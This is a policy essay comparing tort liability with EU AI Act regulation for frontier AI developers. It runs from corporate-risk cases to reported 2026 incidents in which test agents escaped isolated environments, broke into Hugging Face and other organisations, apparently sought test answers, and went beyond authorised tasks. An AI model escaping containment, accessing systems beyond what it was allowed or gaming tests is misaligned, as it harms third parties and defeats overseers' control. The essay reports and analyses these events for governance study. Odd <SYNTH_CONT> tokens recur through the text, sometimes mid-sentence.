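A wealthy company can still ignore its future liability. DuPont used a chemical called C8 to make Teflon at its plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 1984 its executives knew that C8 had reached the local drinking water, and they decided to keep using it. The decision eventually cost DuPont around $1bn. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied internal documents that came out in lawsuits, and concluded in 2017 that polluting had been the profitable choice, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught. They found that ignorance, bad luck and poor governance did not explain the decision.

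Delay alone greatly weakens deterrence. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a $1bn bill due in 30 years at only $57m today, or $14m if it thought it had a one-in-four chance of having to pay. Discounting matters less for AI because victims of a sudden AI disaster would sue much sooner. Secrecy could matter as much as delay. The public learned about C8 largely because an American court made DuPont hand over its files.

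DuPont at least made a calculation, but managers often don't when a loss is unlikely. In a 1987 review of interviews with American and Israeli executives, James March and Zur Shapira found that the executives paid little attention to probabilities. They thought of risk as the size of a plausible loss and tended to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious. A manager who treats a 0.5% chance as zero expects no liability, whether the damages would be €100bn or €400bn.

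TEPCO left its Fukushima nuclear plant exposed to a large tsunami even though it faced strict liability for accidents. Japanese law made the plant's operator exclusively liable, without any cap. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, well above the plant's defences. The executives asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has since exceeded ¥10tn, and TEPCO survived only with government support.

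In 2022 a Tokyo court found that four of the executives had been careless and ordered them to pay the company ¥13tn. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2025 because it thought the forecast had not been reliable enough to require immediate action. A frontier developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be much less reliable than a tsunami forecast.

Tohoku Electric, which operated under the same law, built its Onagawa plant on higher ground because one of its senior engineers insisted. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's centre, yet it shut down safely. Liability did not stop either company from taking care, but it did not make them equally careful, so the people in charge seem to have mattered more than the law.

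Executive pay can make the problem worse. In Akey and Appel's study, pollution increased mainly at companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Stock options have this effect because their holders gain if a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than the options if it fails. AI companies that pay their staff in options could create the same incentive.

Compulsory insurance may partly overcome managers' neglect of remote risks, because it replaces an unlikely loss with an annual premium. A manager who would dismiss a 0.5% chance of losing €20bn would still notice a €100m premium. Trout adds that the developers who succeed in a race are likely to be those who most underestimate the risks, so each company's own judgment of those risks is unreliable.

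### No accident record, and a race

Michigan's insurers knew what made underground fuel tanks leak because the state had roughly 1,700 leaks a year before 1995. If five frontier developers each had a 0.5% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be one about every 40 years, and an insurer would have to wait centuries to learn which precautions worked. It could learn faster from smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but it would have to assume that developers with fewer small failures were also less likely to cause a catastrophe. That assumption was reasonable for tanks, because the same corrosion causes small leaks and large ones. It may be wrong for a model that behaves well until it is capable of much greater harm.

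The studies also provide little evidence about companies competing to release products first. A petrol station that replaced an old tank lost perhaps a few weeks of business, and its rivals did not gain a lasting advantage. A safeguard that delays a frontier model could cost its developer far more in lost sales than the price of the safeguard. If the €200m safeguard also delayed a launch and lost the developer €500m a year in sales to competitors, it would save the developer only €300m in expected damages, even if the developer were strictly liable and could pay for all the harm. The developer would therefore release the model without the safeguard.

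The closest evidence on this kind of pressure is Akey and Appel's finding that companies near financial distress cut back most on preventing pollution. A developer that fears falling behind may behave similarly, even if it has plenty of cash. If every competitor adopted the safeguard, most of the €500m in lost sales would disappear, and liability would be enough again. But no developer can count on that, because each rival makes its own decision.

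## How have frontier developers responded to liability so far?

In July 2026, two frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. These near misses caused little damage, but they are the first good evidence of how AI companies behave when other people may have a claim against them.

OpenAI ran its tests with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of its agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they were active there for about two and a half days, apparently looking for test answers. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

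*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the incident, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

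### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face had the clearest legal claim. America's federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for damages. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessness if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks.

That argument has weak points. The recklessness provision still requires someone to have entered a computer intentionally, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to enter Hugging Face's. The Act also rules out claims over negligently designed software. Lawyers quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil cases to rely on ordinary negligence, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. They add that more frequent break-ins would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. A developer that discloses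 an incident therefore weakens both its own and its competitors' defences in later cases.

Porcaro wants American courts to treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability, so that developers would be liable however careful they were.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to test any of this. In a CNN interview on 31 July he said that cooperation mattered more than conflict and that a company with about 200 staff had neither the resources nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of the interview. He still thought the law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes. (One Brazilian account, Folha de Pernambuco's *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade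 por ciberataque*, has him promising legal action, but this is probably a misprint.)

Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue also asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and $100m worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. OpenAI did not publicly agree to either request at the time, though Delangue told CNN that the talks were going well.

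His decision made sense for Hugging Face, but it meant that OpenAI owed its main victim no damages. As Shavell warned, a victim deciding whether to sue has little reason to consider everyone else's safety.

A European company in the same position would have had fewer options. The new Product Liability Directive would not help, because the claimant would be a company and because, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, not a product on the market. The company would be left with a fault-based claim under national law and would have to prove what went wrong inside OpenAI's laboratory.

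### The lawsuits that followed

The first lawsuit came from a group whose computers the agents had never accessed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The case is in the San Francisco Superior Court. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, LASST relies on California's computer crime statute and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

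LASST had to explain why it was entitled to sue, because the computer crime statute lets only the owner or lessee of the computer claim damages. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's argument that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. In Germany, LASST could not normally recover such costs, because they are pure economic loss.

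LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change how it develops AI. Private claimants cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so losing the case would cost OpenAI little money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the case still appears to be at an early stage.

State governments have asked for more. At about the same time, Florida's attorney general sought an order to stop OpenAI developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which in California means a harm affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.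 Much of his case concerns possible future harm. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the complaint's warnings of attacks on power grids and hospital systems.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on California's allegations.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, finds the case encouraging because the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. This is true of the Hugging Face attack, but California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. Many of the incidents may have harmed nobody, but if an undisclosed one damaged a business, the owner may not know that an AI developer was involved. A state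 attorney general can subpoena information before suing, which a private victim generally cannot do.

### How much OpenAI could have to pay

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, the total would be $88m, less than half a day of OpenAI's revenue.

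The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This could be a larger sum, but the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, and an unreleased model has earned nothing from customers.

The public nuisance claim is probably the most serious threat to OpenAI, because a court can order a defendant to remove a danger before it has hurt many people. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305m after California courts found that the lead paint they had promoted for use in homes was a public nuisance. An order that delayed OpenAI's next model could cost it more than that. Like Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, such an order would address the risk itself, not just losses victims have already suffered.

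In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. American copyright law lets courts award a fixed sum for each work without proof of loss, up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, and the class action combined the authors' claims. The settlement shows that a frontier developer will pay heavily and change its conduct when the possible award is far above the victims' actual losses, but European law seldom exposes developers to such awards.

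### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's most detailed public statement about its own liability is its October prospectus. In it, Anthropic warned that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims, and that limits on liability in its contracts might not protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Unlike a customer who signed such a contract, a stranger whose computers an agent damages would not have agreed to those limits.

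Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. Its insurance did not cover the whole copyright settlement.

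The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to list everything. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this makes the warnings more meaningful than Anthropic's earlier ones, which had also helped its brand. But liability to investors pushes a company to describe a danger, which it can do thoroughly without spending any more on preventing it.

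In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same document as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

### Why did developers pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work after July. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and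 security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A few days later the press reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

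The reported reasons are all about safety, and none involves damages. But companies choose their public reasons knowing that regulators and opposing lawyers will read them, so they may also have other motives.

OpenAI is unlikely to have slowed down for fear of having to pay Hugging Face. Delangue had already ruled out suing before the first pause, and two weeks of lost training probably cost OpenAI more than Hugging Face could have claimed. Fear of later lawsuits is a more plausible motive. OpenAI now cites its slowdown and the withheld model in response to LASST's suit, and a judge has less reason to forbid something a company has already stopped. Californian law also prevents claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so OpenAI could tighten its safeguards without giving them such evidence.

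Developers also faced pressure from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers, and the European Commission was inquiring into the incidents. In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted, according to Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026).

Concern about customers may explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra better than any lawsuit, because an agent that exceeded its instructions would have harmed them first. Staff also had some influence. Anthropic called for the industry to slow down shortly after one of its researchers resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

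The share sales could have made developers more or less cautious, because companies raising money want to look careful but also want to show new models and rising sales. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, so it was already preparing to list when the break-ins came to light. OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors in September. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could hurt its business. That gives Anthropic a reason to want its competitors to be careful as well.

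The public evidence is not enough to separate these influences. The same few developers faced lawsuits, investigations, worried staff and impatient investors within about three months, so there is no comparison group like the ones in the Texas and Michigan studies. It is also quite possible that the managers were simply alarmed by what their models had done. California's case might eventually provide better evidence if the court makes OpenAI hand over the emails in which its managers decided to pause.

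### Lobbying for and against liability

Bessent also accused the AI companies of wanting the government to give them a "liability shield". None of them has published a request in those words, but OpenAI asked for something similar in March 2025, in its submission to the White House on a national AI plan. It suggested that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should receive liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

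Anthropic has publicly taken the opposite position. In its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) proposed that complying with federal rules should not in itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also wanted to preserve ordinary state claims for damages in areas that Congress had not expressly taken over. This view may be sincere, and it may also suit a company that expects to be more careful than its rivals. The proposal concerns American law, so it leaves open what Anthropic would accept in Europe.

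After the hacks, OpenAI proposed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments impose new security duties on developers, users, and the firms that run or resell models, each for the systems they control. These shared duties could also help a defendant in court. The agents exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's software, and a developer could argue that a victim who had left such flaws open should bear part of the loss. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

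US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems. Some press reports have credited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with supporting a framework for models that can attack on their own, but his best-documented remarks from that time are about regulation in general. In September he backed Anthropic's call to slow down. Digi24's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și „lucruri rele* reports that, in a Politico interview published on 5 October, he said OpenAI favoured lighter regulation and the world should accept some bad outcomes, such as hacks and scams, in return for the benefits of AI. But he called catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control, unacceptable, according to УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*.

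His reported remarks do not address who should compensate the victims of the hacks and scams he would accept.

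## What do the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models do that liability cannot?

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, but a regulator can act even when the victim does not sue. The AI Act requires frontier developers to look for and reduce dangers in their models even if nobody has suffered a loss, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026.

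### Which models the duties cover

According to the European Commission's online *Article 51* page, a model is classified as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. Under Recital 111, these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses computing power to approximate them, which is why it sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

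Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this test, or of learning that it will. Companies book computing power well in advance, so a developer will often know before training ends. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate this. The Commission can also designate a model itself, considering factors such as how autonomously the model works, how many people use it and which tools it can access.

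Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are systemic-risk models. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the exemption exists because a company can no longer supervise how people use a model it has given away. But the company did control the decision to release it. A developer that publishes the weights of a very capable model therefore remains subject to the Act, although it might escape the new Product Liability Directive.

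Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model as well as from selling or using it;
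- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer therefore has to consider many losses that no claimant could recover, such as human extinction or the cost of a national lockdown. This duty applies without anyone having to value the losses in money or identify a person entitled to claim them.

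### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

A duty to "assess and reduce" risk leaves a great deal open. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to make it more specific. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and a developer that signs it agrees to do roughly the following:

1. Write a framework that explains how it will judge risks and which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards.
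2. Examine each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Test the model for these dangers, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
4. Compare the remaining risk with the limits in its framework, and go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.
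5. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
6. Monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025 because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same duties, but Article 53 requires companies that don't follow the Code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

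### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate the model itself if these are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, and it may discuss the problem with the company first.

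Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission can do this if the developer breaks the Act's rules, gives incorrect or misleading information, fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, as a claimant must in a fault-based case, but it does not have to prove that the breach caused anyone damage. The developer can respond to preliminary findings before the decision and can then go to the CJEU, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

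OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $70bn a year in September 2026. That figure probably overstates its turnover for the whole of 2026, because sales grew during the year, but even a turnover of $70bn would cap a fine in 2027 at $2.1bn, or about €1.75bn at $1.20 to the euro. That is less than 2% of the €100bn accident in the worked example. Alphabet's cap, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about €10bn.

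The Commission can fine a developer for lacking a safeguard even when nothing has gone wrong. If it fined developers only after disasters, a €1.75bn maximum would add almost nothing to deterrence. Without the safeguard, the chance of a disaster is 0.5% a year, so the developer would expect to pay €8.75m a year in fines, against the safeguard's cost of €200m. With fines possible before a disaster, the maximum fine would justify buying the safeguard if a developer without it faced an 11% chance of that fine each year. If the Commission typically imposed a fifth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 57%.

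A fine could also add to the incentive that liability provides. The strictly liable developer with €50bn in assets refused the safeguard because it would save only €150m a year in expected damages. If that developer had OpenAI's turnover, avoiding a 3% annual chance of the maximum fine would save it another €52m a year in expectation, and it would buy the safeguard.

Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. If, hypothetically, a fifth of OpenAI's sales came from the EU, each month without them would cost nearly €1bn, so two months would cost more than the largest possible fine. The threat is weaker for a developer that sells little in Europe, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the company from running it in California.

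### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received it.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), in The Next Web, reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

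Accounts differ on whether the Commission confirmed the names that day. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke in Dublin about information requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* treated her speech as confirmation, but Constantin reports that she did not name the companies. She did name them in November, when she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

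The small French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) that the companies replied on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, and it has fined neither.

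Five months after the break-ins became public, the Commission was still collecting information. By then OpenAI had paused and resumed training, released one flagship model and shelved the next. Formal proceedings could take much longer, since the Commission must set out preliminary findings and hear the company's defence before it can impose a fine. The Commission's requests for information may already have had some effect, because a company that expects to answer detailed questions about its test environments has a reason to inspect them.

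### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that this exclusion appears both in the article on the Act's scope and in its definition of a general-purpose model. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no case over incidents during tests.

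A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Compliance would then depend on luck, because two developers could run the same careless test and only the one whose agents got out would have broken the rules. The duty would work much like liability, with a fine instead of damages, and would start only once the danger was outside the laboratory.

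Bloomberg's sources described a theory that would allow the Commission to act earlier by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this theory some support, since Article 55 covers risks that arise from developing a model and the notification duty can begin before training ends. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also says that an exemption for models used only inside a company does not extend to systemic-risk models, but this statement concerns a model the developer has built into a system that is already on sale or in use. A court could also decide that Article 55 refers only to the development of models that later reach the market.

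Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points to another limit on the exclusion for work before release, which does not cover tests under real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that it never intended to test its agents on real companies. The Commission would have a much easier case if a model was already on sale when it broke in. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that the Claude models involved in Anthropic's incidents included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If either was available in the EU when the incidents occurred, the exclusion would not apply to it.

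If the sceptical lawyers are right, neither the Act nor the new Product Liability Directive covers a model still in the laboratory, and only national fault-based liability would. Such liability could apply to a disaster that begins during testing, but only if someone survived to sue and could prove carelessness.

### Shavell's four factors, applied to frontier AI

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they cause, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to run.

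Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability. A company can find the cheapest way to reduce its risks, whereas a regulator might demand the wrong precaution. A frontier developer knows far more than the AI Office about how it trained its model and what its tests found. But it may know less than governments about how terrorists or hostile states would build a weapon, since much of that information is secret.

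Developers also know less about their own models than a chemical company knows about its tanks. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, according to Hardwareluxx. Expected liability had not made it look earlier. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer can warn the others, while a developer that fears lawsuits would rather keep its reports private. Developers therefore have less of a knowledge advantage over regulators than companies in most industries do.

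Ability to pay clearly favours regulation for the largest disasters, because the AI Office can require precautions however little the company could pay in damages. Most developers could also pay a fine of 3% of turnover in full. The maximum fine is never below €15m, which matters for start-ups that might have little turnover but a very capable model. A start-up that is nearly out of money might ignore even that.

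Regulation also has the advantage that the Commission can act when no victim is able or willing to sue. But the Commission has to know about the problem, and Virkkunen admitted that it had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies had reported others. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public. A developer that also kept them from the AI Office could escape regulation as well as lawsuits.

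Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to be paid every year. Frontier AI is unusual because there are so few companies to supervise. The Commission said in 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff. At an assumed €150,000 each, 140 staff would cost €21m a year. If their work led one developer to buy the safeguard it would otherwise have refused, society would gain €100m a year, net of the safeguard's cost. Developers' compliance costs could be much larger than the AI Office's budget, especially if testing delays a launch.

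Lawsuits over a mass disaster are also expensive. In 2005 the research organisation RAND estimated that victims had received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on American asbestos litigation, with the rest going mainly to lawyers and other costs.

### Why the two can work better together

Shavell concluded that societies are broadly right to regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment and to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows mathematically that using both is generally better than using one. The regulator in the model does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives the dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires,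 although a weak one if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay full damages. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability.

The AI Office is better placed than Shavell's regulator because it can examine each of a handful of developers separately. But it would need to know each developer's risks well, and because new models come out every few months, its knowledge would soon be out of date.

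In the *American Economic Review* in 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave a different reason for using both liability and regulation. They considered a fault rule under which companies cannot be sure how much care a court will require. This uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care, and a safety regulation can correct this. The regulation should demand less than it would without liability, because the fear of being found careless still pushes the company beyond the minimum.

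For frontier developers in Europe, this uncertainty is probably large. Suppose the developer with €50bn in assets thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would require the safeguard, and that a careless developer pays for every accident. Going without the safeguard would cost it an average of €125m a year in damages, which is less than the €200m cost of the safeguard, so it does not buy it.

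Now suppose the AI Office requires a cheaper part of the safeguard, such as automatic monitoring without the team of human reviewers. This part costs €120m a year and cuts the annual chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.35%. The developer must spend that money anyway, so it only decides whether to spend another €80m on the rest. Its remaining expected liability is half of 0.35% of €50bn, or €87.5m. That is more than €80m, so it buys the whole safeguard.

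| Rule | Yearly spending on safety | Yearly expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rule alone | €0 | €500m | €500m |
| Minimum standard alone | €120m | €350m | €470m |
| Both | €200m | €200m | €400m |

The figures are invented, and slightly different ones would change the developer's decision. If the rest of the safeguard cost €90m rather than €80m, the developer would do only the minimum. The combination also fails if courts treat the minimum as all that the law requires, because the developer would then have no liability left to avoid. A minimum also doesn't help when uncertainty makes a company take too much care, because the company would already be doing more than the regulator asked.

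### The case against relying on the AI Office

Critics doubt that the AI Office has the resources to do this work. Its 140 planned posts also cover tasks such as promoting European AI, and it competes for technical staff with companies that pay far more. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), a Tech Policy Press podcast, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute reports that Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, is dissatisfied with enforcement of the Act and thinks companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. The Commission can gain expertise by hiring outside experts and consulting a panel of scientists, but this does not give it more officials to run several investigations at once.

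The rules also lag behind the technology. Under Recital 111, the computing threshold should be updated as training becomes more efficient, but it was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers can now build capable models with less computing power, partly by training them on the outputs of larger ones. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only if it knows the model exists.

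Regulators cannot write a rule against a danger they have not thought of. The July break-ins happened while developers were testing their models' hacking ability, a kind of testing that the Act and the Code encourage. The Code listed loss of control among its four dangers, but only after the agents had escaped did the Commission begin asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Liability depends less on such foresight, because a strictly liable developer pays for the harm whatever caused it and so has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

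Because developers know more than the regulator, the Code lets each developer define acceptable risk itself. One company could treat a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe as too high while another accepted 0.5%, and the AI Office would have to show that the second company's limit was inadequate. Nobody can measure either probability well. The AI Office can fine a company for misleading it, and in November 2025 the Commission opened a confidential channel for employees to report breaches, but most of the evidence still comes from the company under investigation.

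Political pressure could also weaken the Commission's enforcement. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission negotiates with Washington on trade and could delay a case or impose a smaller fine to protect other European interests. A private claimant, such as a widow suing over her husband's death, would not have to weigh those interests.

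## Would complying with the AI Act shield a developer from a negligence claim?

Liability can push developers beyond the AI Act's minimum only if those who meet it can still lose in court. The Act leaves that question to other laws. According to Cyber Security 360, the Act does not directly change civil liability rules, and its Recital 9 preserves people's existing rights to compensation.

### Compliance as evidence of care

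In most European countries, a company can follow every public rule and still be negligent. German law expects anyone who creates a danger to take reasonable precautions against it. Judges use official limits and technical standards to decide what is reasonable, but they do not treat them as a complete list of the precautions required. In a 1998 contract dispute over soundproofing, the Federal Court of Justice described Germany's DIN standards as private recommendations that may match good practice or fall behind it.

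The same court took a strict view of industry custom in 2009. A BMW's side airbags had gone off when the car hit potholes, and the driver blamed them for his stroke. The court held that a manufacturer must use the safest design that science and technology allow, as long as it can reasonably be expected to adopt it. Industry practice does not settle the question, because a whole industry can lag behind. Learned Hand had reasoned the same way about the tugboats without radios.

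Dutch law treats official permission in a similar way. In a case decided in 1972, a man had a permit to dump household rubbish on his land, and the rubbish attracted birds that damaged his neighbour's orchard. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that the permit did not in itself protect him from the neighbour's claim.

The Principles of European Tort Law, published in 2005, are a group of legal scholars' attempt to set out what national systems have in common. They are not binding, though the Dutch Supreme Court has cited them. They define fault as an intentional or negligent violation of the required standard of conduct, which is that of a reasonable person in the circumstances, including how dangerous the activity is and the value of the interest at stake (Hinteregger 2023, *Art 4:102 Principles of European Tort Law*). The same article requires courts to consider rules that prescribe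 or forbid conduct when they set the standard. So complying with the AI Act would count in a developer's favour and breaching it would count against the developer, but neither would decide the case.

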